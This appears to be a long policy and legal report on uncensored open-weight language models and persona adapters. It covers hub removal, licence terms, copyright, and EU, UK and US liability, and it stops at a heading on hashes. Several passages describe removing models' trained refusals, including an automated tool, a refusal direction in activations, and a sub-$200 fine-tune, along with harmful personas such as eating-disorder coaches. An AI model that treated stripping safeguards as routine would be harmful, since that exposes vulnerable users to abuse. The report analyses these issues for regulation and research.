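People who doubt the value of removal point out that the files are easy to copy. Redistributors' copies can stay online after a hub deletes the original, and nobody can delete the copies on users' own computers. Skilled attackers don't need a hub, because they can download the developer's official model and remove its refusals themselves. This takes less skill than it once did, because an automated tool for it already exists.

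Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that doing this in private is different from offering the result to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, similarly said that nearly the best capabilities were now available to anyone, whatever their intent. On this view, removal is worthwhile even if it stops only people who lack the skill or motivation to modify a model themselves. Kurtz has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells protection against cyberattacks.

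Concentrated supply also favours removal, since three accounts published about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Hugging Face could reduce the supply of ready-to-run versions by persuading those accounts to leave out certain models, rather than pursuing a thousand separate makers. However, others could take their place, as the people who archived Civitai's adapters did. One of the three accounts converts models of every kind, so banning it would also remove many ordinary models.

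Removal therefore probably affects casual users more than skilled ones, so how useful it is depends on the harm. A beginner who wants to try hacking may give up when the first few links fail, but a capable criminal group may find a way around a ban. Cruel or manipulative companions mostly put ordinary users at risk, so making such adapters less visible could help a good deal. However, someone who actively wants a character that encourages an eating disorder has the easier option of writing a character card and using it with an uncensored model.

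Persona adapters are much smaller than uncensored models, so they are easier to share without a hub. They are also harder to recreate, because a general tool can remove refusals from a new model, but reproducing a particular persona is more difficult without its training data. If a hub removes a harmful persona before many people have copied it, replacing it may take substantial work. Once the file is circulating, its small size makes it very hard to suppress.

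Claims about what removal achieves are mostly inferences from related cases. Nobody appears to have measured how many people found another copy after a hub removed a language model or a persona adapter, or how many gave up. A hub could help answer this by publishing when it removed each model, how many downloads the model had, and how soon matching files reappeared.

### Security work, research and fiction

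Many people have good reasons to want models that refuse less. Security professionals attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, and a model that refuses to discuss an exploit is of little use for this. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". The studies of applications built on uncensored models classed only a minority of the applications as malicious.

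Researchers also need access. They can compare a model with and without its refusals to learn how safety training works, and use models that produce abuse to build better filters. But Andrew Arditi, who helped discover that one direction in a model's activations could control refusal, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the models people have made with the technique.

GitHub faced a similar dispute over ordinary security software. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, which hacking groups were already attacking. Security researchers protested because they routinely publish such demonstrations once a fix is available, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule than it had first proposed. It now focuses on attackers who use its servers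 to deliver malware during an attack. According to GitHub's documentation, restrictions usually mean requiring people to log in, are temporary where feasible, and are not meant to purge dual-use content permanently. Makers of restricted content can appeal.

GitHub's policy is a reasonable template for handling disputes, but its central test, evidence of an active attack, would not transfer well to language models. GitHub may see the traffic when attackers use it to deliver malware, but a model hub does not see how a model is used after download. A hub that waited for such evidence would leave nearly every uncensored model online.

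Removing a file is easier to justify when it has few legitimate uses. An uncensored model can write a war novel, answer a nurse's question about overdoses or help with a crime. DeepNude, software that produced fake nude images of women, had almost no other use, so legitimate users lost very little when GitHub quickly disabled copies of it in 2019. Gorwa and Veale could still find copies on GitHub in 2023. Persona adapters also vary in how narrow their purpose is. A hub would lose almost nothing of value by removing an adapter designed to coach people with eating disorders not to eat, but it would need a much stronger reason to remove one that plays a fictional murderer.

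## What do licences require of people who share adapters?

An open-weight model usually comes with a licence from its developer, separate from the rules of the hub that hosts it. The licence may limit how people use the model and set conditions for sharing modified versions. The licences for older Llama and Gemma models contain safety terms that could apply to a persona adapter, but several newer models have no such terms. People often drop these terms when they modify and repost a model, and it is doubtful how far developers could enforce them in court.

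### The main types of licence

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use, change and share a model for any purpose. But anyone who redistributes the work must include the full licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*).

Responsible-AI licences add limits on use. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote a widely used template called OpenRAIL-M, which has 13 restrictions. Users may not harass people or impersonate them without consent, and they must make clear that generated content comes from a machine. They also may not exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as its age or mental characteristics, to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way, a restriction that could apply to a manipulative companion. Anyone who shares a derivative must include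 the same restrictions in its licence.

Some companies write their own licences. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires people who share the model or a derivative to include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". If they used Llama to train or fine-tune another AI model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* applies the naming rule to Llama 3.1 and later versions, which include Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most adapters in Liu and colleagues' count. If an adapter counts as an AI model, naming one "Pirate Captain" would break the rule.

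Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is part of the licence. It prohibits promoting self-harm or eating disorders, presenting the model's output as human-made, and taking any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Publishing an adapter designed to remove Llama 4's refusals would therefore break the policy, but publishing a pirate-persona adapter that weakened them by accident probably would not. Meta invites researchers who want to use the model in a prohibited way to email the company, which considers requests case by case.

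Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Like OpenRAIL-M, they require people who share a derivative to pass on the use restrictions. Under NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025, a user's rights end automatically if the user reduces "the efficacy of" a safety guardrail without a similar replacement suited to the use. The clause doesn't mention intent, so if "guardrail" includes trained refusals, a persona maker could lose the licence by weakening them without noticing.

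| Licence | What people must include when they share a derivative | Naming rule | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Licence text and notices | None | None |
| OpenRAIL-M | Licence text, notices of changes and binding use restrictions | None | 13 restrictions |
| Llama 4 | Licence text and "Built with Llama" | "Llama" at the start of a trained model's name | Separate policy, which prohibits removing safety measures |
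| Gemma, before version 4 | Terms, notices of changes and binding use restrictions | None | Separate policy on prohibited uses |

Use restrictions vary a good deal between developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Harassment and misinformation were the most common subjects, each in 26 policies, while only seven policies mentioned weapons. Someone who merges models from several developers may have to comply with each developer's restrictions.

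### Newer models have fewer restrictions

In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma model under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), developers wanted familiar terms and freedom from "prescriptive terms of service". On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) published a new model agreement without the guardrail clause. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local use, which Hugging Face (2026) lists as Apache 2.0.

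These licences give a developer no contractual basis for objecting to an uncensored version or an abusive persona, though the law and the hub's rules still apply. Removing Gemma 4's refusals doesn't break Apache 2.0, because the licence has no term about refusals. An adapter maker can attach safety terms to the adapter, but those terms don't cover the base model, so a user who dislikes them can write a character card or train another adapter instead.

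### Is an adapter a derivative of its base model?

Each licence defines a derivative differently, and none of the ones described here mentions adapters. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* excludes works that "remain separable from" the original from its definition of derivative works. An adapter file seems to fit this exclusion, because it contains only its own thin matrices, and a user can attach or detach it without changing the base model. But training calculated those matrices by running the base model, and they are useless without it. Whether an adapter counts as a derivative makes little difference under Apache 2.0, since a derivative has to include notices but doesn't have to restrict use.

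The question matters more for restrictive licences. Google's definition includes "works based on Gemma", which seems broad enough to cover an adapter trained on a Gemma model, and OpenRAIL-M has almost the same wording. Both definitions can also cover a model that contains none of the original weights. For example, if a maker has Gemma write dialogue and uses it to train an adapter that makes a different model perform like Gemma, the result could be a Gemma derivative. To show which terms apply, a provenance record would have to name both the base model and the model that wrote the training data.

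Meta's licence uses the term "derivative works" without defining it. In its FAQ, Meta treats a product that incorporates Llama as a derivative, but says a model trained only on Llama's output might not be based on Llama. An adapter falls between these examples because it contains no Llama weights but cannot run without them.

Some licence restrictions apply even if an adapter is not a derivative of the base model, because training the adapter requires using the base model, and the licence covers that use. Llama 4's policy also prohibits helping other people to remove safety measures, whatever form the help takes.

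US copyright law has a separate test, which requires a derivative work to be "substantially similar" to a particular original (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). An adapter's numbers don't resemble the base model's weights, so an unmerged adapter probably isn't a derivative work under this test. A merged model is much closer to a copy, since it reproduces the base model with fairly small changes. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) takes a broader view, in which fine-tuning produces a derivative of both the original model and the new training data.

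### Does copyright protect model weights?

If copyright does not protect a model's weights, nobody can infringe copyright by copying or modifying them, and the licence can operate only as a contract. Henderson and Lemley think this is probably the position in the United States.

US copyright may not protect a model's weights, for two reasons. First, it requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office will not register material when a machine determined its creative elements. Developers choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. Second, copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

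Copyright protects compiled software, which, like a model's weights, is a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no human-written text corresponds to the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of training data, because most developers gather other people's material automatically. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the same weights with different software.

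Developers may also be able to rely on the EU's database right, which has no equivalent in the United States. It protects investment in assembling a collection even when nobody can claim authorship. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* suggests that it could cover weights as a database of numbers.

The same doubts apply to adapters. A maker who writes all of a character's dialogue owns the copyright in that dialogue, but may have no copyright in the matrices trained on it.

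### How terms disappear as people modify a model

Suppose someone downloads an older Gemma model from Google and accepts the terms. They train a persona adapter and publish it with an MIT label. A second person merges the adapter into the model. A redistributor quantises the merged model and uploads it with the licence field blank.

| Stage | Terms that should apply | What the next person sees |
|---|---|---|
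| Gemma model | Google's terms and use restrictions | The terms, on the official page |
| Adapter | The same restrictions, a copy of the terms and notices, assuming that the adapter is a derivative | "MIT", and perhaps the base model's name |
| Merged model | All of the above; the file now contains Gemma's weights | Whatever label the second person chose |
| Quantised copy | All of the above | No licence information |

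The mistake begins with the adapter, which its maker released under the MIT label alone. That label suggests that users may do anything they like, which the maker had no authority to promise. Google allows makers to add their own terms to their modifications if those terms don't conflict with Google's. The maker could have offered their own contribution under MIT and passed on Gemma's restrictions with it.

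By the last stage, a user may never have seen Google's terms, which are meant to apply to anyone who uses Gemma, wherever they got it. But Henderson and Lemley note that most US courts enforce online terms only if the user had reasonable notice of them, and that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. A blank licence field does not itself give the user permission. The user needs a licence to copy the weights if copyright protects them, but may otherwise be free to copy them.

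Laufer and colleagues looked for this kind of change on Hugging Face by comparing each derived model's licence with that of the model it came from. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The researchers conclude that market pressure and habit encourage openness more than the threat of legal action discourages it.

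In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 6,999 popular models into about 136,000 GitHub projects and classified 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and projects as licence violations. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with AI-specific licences kept such a licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted AI licences. About 85% of the violations involved a project with a permissive licence using a model with an AI-specific one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. A compatibility table from the European Commission's licensing tool, which has no rules for AI-specific restrictions, gave 3.2% for the same stage. The researchers identified projects by finding code that loads a model by name. If that code only downloads the model from its official page, the project isn't redistributing the weights and may have no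 duty to pass on the terms.

Jewitt and colleagues (2026) checked whether people meet the much simpler conditions of permissive licences. Of 4,077 models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications, 74.2% had both. Of the applications that used a model with the right documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

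The researchers warn that people who use a model without the required documents may be infringing copyright. That risk is smaller if copyright doesn't protect weights. The missing documents still weaken accountability, because they would have shown users who made the model. Neither study measured adapters separately, so the rate at which persona adapters lose these documents is unknown.

### Who can enforce a licence?

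A developer can try to sue someone who breaks its licence. If it owns a copyright in the weights, it can bring an infringement claim even against someone who never accepted the licence. But US courts allow such a claim only when the broken term is a condition of the copyright permission. For other terms, the developer has to sue for breach of contract, generally against someone who agreed to them. Some courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

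Someone harmed by a persona is usually not a party to the licence and ordinarily can't sue to enforce it. If an adapter encourages a user to stop eating, for instance, the breach of Llama's policy is between Meta and whoever broke it, so the user or their family would need a different legal claim.

Henderson and Lemley found that, as of December 2024, some companies had suspended accounts, but no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Even the developers of image generators had not sued, although their licences almost universally prohibit nonconsensual intimate images. When people used open image models to make such images, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the websites involved under California's business law. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

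Ending a licence has little practical effect on a downloaded file. Google can require someone who breaks the Gemma terms to delete every copy of the model and its derivatives, and it reserves the right to restrict use remotely. But BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to a related licence, acknowledges that a model has no built-in mechanism for restricting its use.

Licence terms are more useful to a hub, which can remove a file by citing a breach, without going to court. Hugging Face did this with a voice model of Xi Jinping.

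Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They worry that broad private terms discourage legitimate research and competition, though they accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. Klyman similarly worries that researchers could lose access if companies enforce their policies strictly.

### Personas of real people and owned characters

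A persona can also infringe the rights of people who have nothing to do with the model. An actor or a film studio can bring a claim without having agreed to a licence, whether or not copyright protects model weights.

For personas that imitate real people, the most relevant US law is the right of publicity. Many states recognise it, and it mainly restricts commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. A company that charges for conversations with an imitation of a singer therefore runs a greater risk than a fan who shares a free adapter. Satire has more protection. A persona that makes false and damaging statements about someone could also lead to a defamation claim.

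Some model licences also restrict impersonation. BigScience's template prohibits it without consent, while Meta allows it with consent, authorisation or a legal right. Neither defines impersonation, but a chatbot that convinces users they are talking to a real politician would be a much clearer violation than an obvious parody.

Copyright can protect a distinctive fictional character as well as the text or film in which it appears. This protection eventually expires, and Henderson and Lemley give the example of Mickey Mouse, whose earliest version, from *Steamboat Willie*, is now in the public domain. An adapter based on that version carries less copyright risk than one based on a recent film. Amateur writers have rights too, so someone who trains an adapter on another person's character card may need permission.

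Training on scripts or novels also raises the question of whether copying them was lawful. US courts decide fair use case by case, and Jewitt and colleagues point to two recent AI cases with different outcomes. Labelling the adapter "MIT" doesn't make the copying lawful, because its maker cannot license rights that belong to a studio or an author.

The maker may also have to cover the base model developer's costs. Under the Llama 4 licence, users must indemnify Meta against third-party claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model. If a studio sued Meta over a persona built on Llama 4, Meta could try to recover its losses from the adapter's maker, provided it could identify them.

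## Who is legally responsible for a shared adapter?

In the EU, the UK and the US, most of the relevant legal duties fall on companies that host files or run chatbots, and few fall on the person who made the adapter. None of the AI laws described here requires hobbyists to test the persona adapters they publish for language models or to record where those adapters came from. The clearest exceptions concern sexual images. The UK has passed a criminal law that covers files made to generate child abuse images, and since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent.

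General law still applies to everyone, including in cases that AI laws leave out. For example, someone who uses an adapter to commit fraud or defame a person can be liable.

### When does an adapter maker become a model provider?

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. The provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. It must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts most open-source models from this. If an adapter maker counted as a provider, EU law would require at least part of a provenance record.

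The law firm Freshfields explains that under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). The Commission assumes a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

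Llama 3.1 8B has roughly eight billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A persona maker who trained an adapter on 10,000 conversations of 800 tokens each, going through them three times, would process 24 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
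| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of the above | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Training the persona | 6 × 8 billion × 24 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is about 200,000 times the compute used in the persona run. The real gap is larger, because adapter training freezes the base model's weights and so skips some of the six operations. To reach the threshold, the maker would have to train on five trillion tokens. Freshfields adds that a maker who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute can use a fallback threshold, which for most general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations. This is still almost 29,000 times the compute used in the persona run.

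The test still appears to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, and according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, the amendment did not roll back anything that already applied. Almost no maker of a persona adapter will therefore become a provider of a general-purpose model. Merging and quantisation also take very little computing power, so redistributors are just as far below the threshold.

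The test is weak because it measures how much training somebody did, and a small amount of training can do a lot of damage. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all of a large model's refusals for less than $200. Such a change arguably counts anyway. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the assessment as case by case, so the Commission might claim that an adapter had raised a very capable model's systemic risk with far less compute than the threshold. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark.

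The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, and there seems to be no ruling on the test yet. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), even a maker who became a provider would have duties only for the modification, so a persona maker would have to account for the character's training data but not for Meta's.

### Does the EU's nudification ban cover adapter files?

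The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two prohibited practices. Nobody may supply or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that generates child sexual abuse material.

A supplier breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A supplier of a more general system can also break it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited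 AI practices* that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not permit prohibited practices.

It is debatable whether this ban covers an adapter file, because it applies to an "AI system". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that, under the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when somebody combines it with other components, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete than a model.

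Some commentators read the ban more broadly. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, acknowledges that the ban may not cover model weights in the same way as a finished system, but concludes that anyone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is supplying a prohibited system and may not share it. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system. Neither identifies a provision that treats a weights file as a system.

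Their reading is defensible. The recitals mention open-source releases, so the legislators expected the ban to reach at least some downloadable tools, and an adapter for undressing people has no purpose except to become part of such a tool. But the legislators list AI systems, AI models, tools and components separately elsewhere in the same amendment, so they could have named models and components in the ban and chose words that did not include them.

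The wording therefore favours the narrower reading for a bare adapter file, while an adapter packaged with software that makes it a working tool is clearly a system. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, recommended in October that the rules also cover misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that the researchers did not think the ban clearly did. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. As of 5 December, the ban had applied for only three days, so no court had had time to settle the point.

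Alexandersson also argues that a person who generates such images on a home computer breaks the ban directly. This is doubtful because the ban on use applies to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law may still apply, and Alexandersson mentions Sweden's offences of unlawful breach of privacy and defamation.

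The distinction between a file and a system makes little difference for most persona adapters, because the ban covers images, video, audio and similar material. An adapter that makes a language model write sexual text about a real person therefore appears to fall outside it. The ban could matter for a persona that also speaks in a real person's voice or generates pictures.

### The UK offence aimed at the file itself

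In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not distinguish between a file and a system. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping someone to create them. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which fairly describes a LoRA file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence extends to the whole of the UK, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

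The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but prosecutors cannot use this offence until the government brings it into force. In late July, the official legislation site still marked section 72 as prospective, with no start date. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*, a course description for lawyers, also notes that many of the Act's offences were waiting for commencement regulations.

The offence extends the law to models fine-tuned to produce the images. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) that existing law already banned making, possessing and distributing the images, but did not cover these models. The Act also contains a similar offence for tools made to generate fake intimate images of a person.

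Once in force, the offence could apply to almost everyone who handles such a file, including its maker, redistributors who supply it and users who possess a downloaded copy. A person charged with possession or supply has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it. This defence does not cover making or adapting the file. A company's directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence. A hub that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out.

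The offence's main limit is that somebody must have made or adapted the tool to create abuse images, so it doesn't automatically cover a general image model that a criminal could misuse. A prosecutor could use the training images, the file's name or the maker's messages as evidence of the tool's purpose. The offence also concerns only images, so it wouldn't cover a language-model adapter that role-plays abuse in text unless the adapter helped someone produce pictures, perhaps by writing prompts for an image generator.

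A similar law for harmful personas would be much harder to write, because a child abuse image is illegal in itself, whereas a cruel character's dialogue is usually legal. The nearest UK offence is probably encouraging serious self-harm, under the Online Safety Act 2023. It does not require a particular victim, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to encourage self-harm. The offence might cover someone who made an eating-disorder coach and advertised it as one, but probably not someone whose persona was dangerous by accident.

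### What must a hub do when someone complains?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hub is generally not liable for an illegal file that a user uploads if it does not know the file is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. It must give people an easy way to report illegal content, decide on their reports carefully, and tell the uploader why it removed or restricted something. It has no general duty to monitor what users upload. Shultz and colleagues point out that the law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

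The hub must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators appoint for their expertise in finding illegal content. One of them, the French child-protection group e-Enfance (2026), describes this priority handling as one of the law's main protections for young people. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but only after the Commission has designated them.

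This procedure works poorly for adapters. A report counts as giving the hub knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. Staff can easily do this with a reported photograph, but they can't tell what an adapter does by looking at its file. A hub would find it much harder to ignore a report that included examples of the adapter's output and the base model and settings that produced them. If the adapter is unpleasant but legal, as most abusive characters probably are, the law does not require the hub to remove it, so the decision depends on the hub's own rules.

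French officials have started to test how these duties apply to model hubs. Loupia reported that in July 2026 France's high commissioner for children referred the AI Forensics findings about Hugging Face to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator Arcom, which also supervises how services based in France comply with the Digital Services Act. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission was examining the findings and had pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

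A referral is only a request to investigate, and none of the three bodies appears to have announced an outcome. The complaint was about working applications, which are AI systems on any reading of the AI Act, so a decision against Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily apply to downloadable adapters. When the nudification ban took effect, the Commission sent its first requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not to any model hub.

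In the UK, a site where users upload material for others to find is likely to be a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act, which requires such services to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove illegal content once they know about it. The 2026 Act adds a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images after a report. Osborne Clarke notes that people who ignore a formal order about such images from the regulator, Ofcom, can face criminal charges.

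US law protects hubs more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person harmed by an adapter would have difficulty suing the hub for hosting it, even if the hub had received complaints. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and it doesn't cover material that the hub helped to develop. A hub would have a much weaker claim to protection if it fine-tuned a persona, or ran one on its own servers under its own brand.

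The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host user-generated content have had to remove such images and videos within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A victim could use the Act to remove explicit preview pictures from an adapter's page, but the adapter itself is not an image or video, so the Act's wording gives the victim no right to have it removed.

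### Redistributors

A redistributor passes on a modification that someone else made, through a hub that someone else runs, and the three legal systems treat redistributors differently. Under the UK offence, anyone who passes on a prohibited file supplies it, even if they have converted it to another format. Liability then depends only on whether they knew or should have suspected what the file was. Someone whose account automatically converts thousands of models could say they never looked at it, but a filename that stated its purpose would be a good reason to suspect.

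The EU's nudification ban applies to "placing on the market", which the AI Act defines as making a system available in the EU for the first time. A redistributor who reposts an unchanged tool could argue that someone else had already placed it on the market. The argument is weaker for one who merges an adapter into a model and packages the result as a working program, because the authorities could treat that program as a new system.

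In the US, Section 230 protects users as well as websites when they pass on information from someone else. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2006 to an individual who had reposted another person's article. A redistributor who only quantises a model has a fairly good argument for the same protection, since rounding the weights adds nothing to the model's harmful purpose. Someone who chooses an adapter and merges it has contributed more to the final product. The wording of the statute, which dates from 1996, does not address model files.

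### People who run persona services

Someone who loads an adapter, connects it to an interface and offers it to the public has built an AI system, which carries more definite legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The operator of a persona that claims to be human could therefore be breaking the law.

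The AI Act's older prohibitions matter more for harmful companions than the nudification ban does. They cover systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An operator whose character pressures distressed teenagers to stop eating could breach them. But the authorities would have to show a link between the system's techniques and the harm, which is much harder with a conversational style than with a fake nude photograph.

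The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may give injured users a more direct route to compensation. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and covers medically diagnosed psychological damage. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter would therefore normally be exempt, but a company that builds the same adapter into a paid companion would be liable for the whole product, including the free adapter.

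Osborne Clarke explains that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to the user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and doesn't generate pornography. A private companion chatbot could meet all three conditions, but a site where users publish characters for each other probably would not. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the rules to AI services, but only by making further regulations.

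Several US states have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a procedure for preventing suicide-related content, with extra protections for users the operator knows are minors. It lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

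California law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so a persona service built on an open-weight model could qualify as easily as one built on a company's own model. But the law's duties fall on the "operator", the person who makes the chatbot platform available to users. Someone who only uploads an adapter does not seem to fit that description, and when a hobbyist runs the adapter at home, there is no separate operator.

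Users can also sue under ordinary liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer to proceed. The plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old user who died by suicide. The judge let her argue that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on either point. The case also concerned a company that ran the model, the characters and the app. If a persona package were assembled from strangers' files, a court would also have to decide which part was defective.

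### Developers of base models

Under the AI Act, a base model's developer remains the provider of its own model, however others modify it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include how easily refusals can be removed. A developer's exposure under the nudification ban is narrower, because developers of general systems need safeguards that withstand foreseeable misuse but not "significant technical modification".

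The legislators did not define "significant modification", and adapters make the term hard to apply. Training a new adapter takes some skill and equipment, so a model developer could reasonably call it a significant modification, but downloading and attaching a finished one takes only a few minutes. If courts considered only the final user's effort, developers might have to anticipate every popular adapter on a hub, whereas they would face little legal risk from adapters if courts also counted the work of making them.

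According to the recitals, safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system. When developers learn that people are getting around the safeguards, what they are expected to do depends partly on how they released the system. For an open-weight model, that might mean strengthening the next release. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch has warned against making open-model developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this could stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies.

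In the UK, a developer of a general-purpose model has probably not made it "for use" in creating abuse images and so would not commit the offence. In the US, the Character.AI lawsuit may show how a claim against a developer could work, since the judge also allowed claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component of the app. But Google had close business ties to Character.AI, while the developer of an open-weight model usually has no relationship with the people who adapt it and may not know they exist.

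## Can a provenance record show where an adapter came from?

A provenance record can show where an adapter came from, but only if its maker fills it in honestly and everyone who later converts the file adds to it. Makers often leave fields blank, and today's hubs rarely check the ones they fill in. Merging or quantising a model also creates a new file that doesn't match the old record. Researchers can recover some of the missing history by comparing the models themselves.

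### What a record should contain

Someone investigating a harmful adapter would want to know who made it and how, and would need a way to confirm that its provenance record belongs to the file. Hugging Face already collects some of this information.

| Information | Why it matters | What Hugging Face collects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact base model version | The adapter may behave differently on another release | The base model's name, if the maker enters it |
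| File hash | It ties the record to one particular file | A hash of each large file, which the hub calculates |
| Maker | Somebody has to answer questions about the file | An account name, which can be a pseudonym |
| Training data | It may explain the adapter's behaviour | Dataset names, if the maker enters them |
| Training method | Other people can examine or repeat it | A label such as "adapter" or "merge", with any details in free text |
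| Licence | It sets the terms for sharing the file | A licence field, if the maker fills it in |
| Parent adapters | They show what went into a merge | A list of parent models, without their proportions |
| Date | It helps to show which file came first | The upload date and a history of changes |

Most information about an adapter's origin comes from the model card, which makers do not have to write. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card starts with a block of structured fields, and the hub uses the base-model field to link each model to its parents and descendants. The hub works out whether the model is an adapter, a merge, a quantised copy or a fine-tuned version of its base, unless the maker specifies this.

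The base-model field may not identify the exact model an adapter was trained on, because it contains the name of a repository whose owner can replace the files without changing the name. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course guide, advises adapter makers to record the exact revision of the base model and the chat template, which is the format in which software arranges a conversation for the model. Someone who tries to reproduce the answers that caused harm may get different ones if they use the wrong revision or template.

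### How hashes and signatures work

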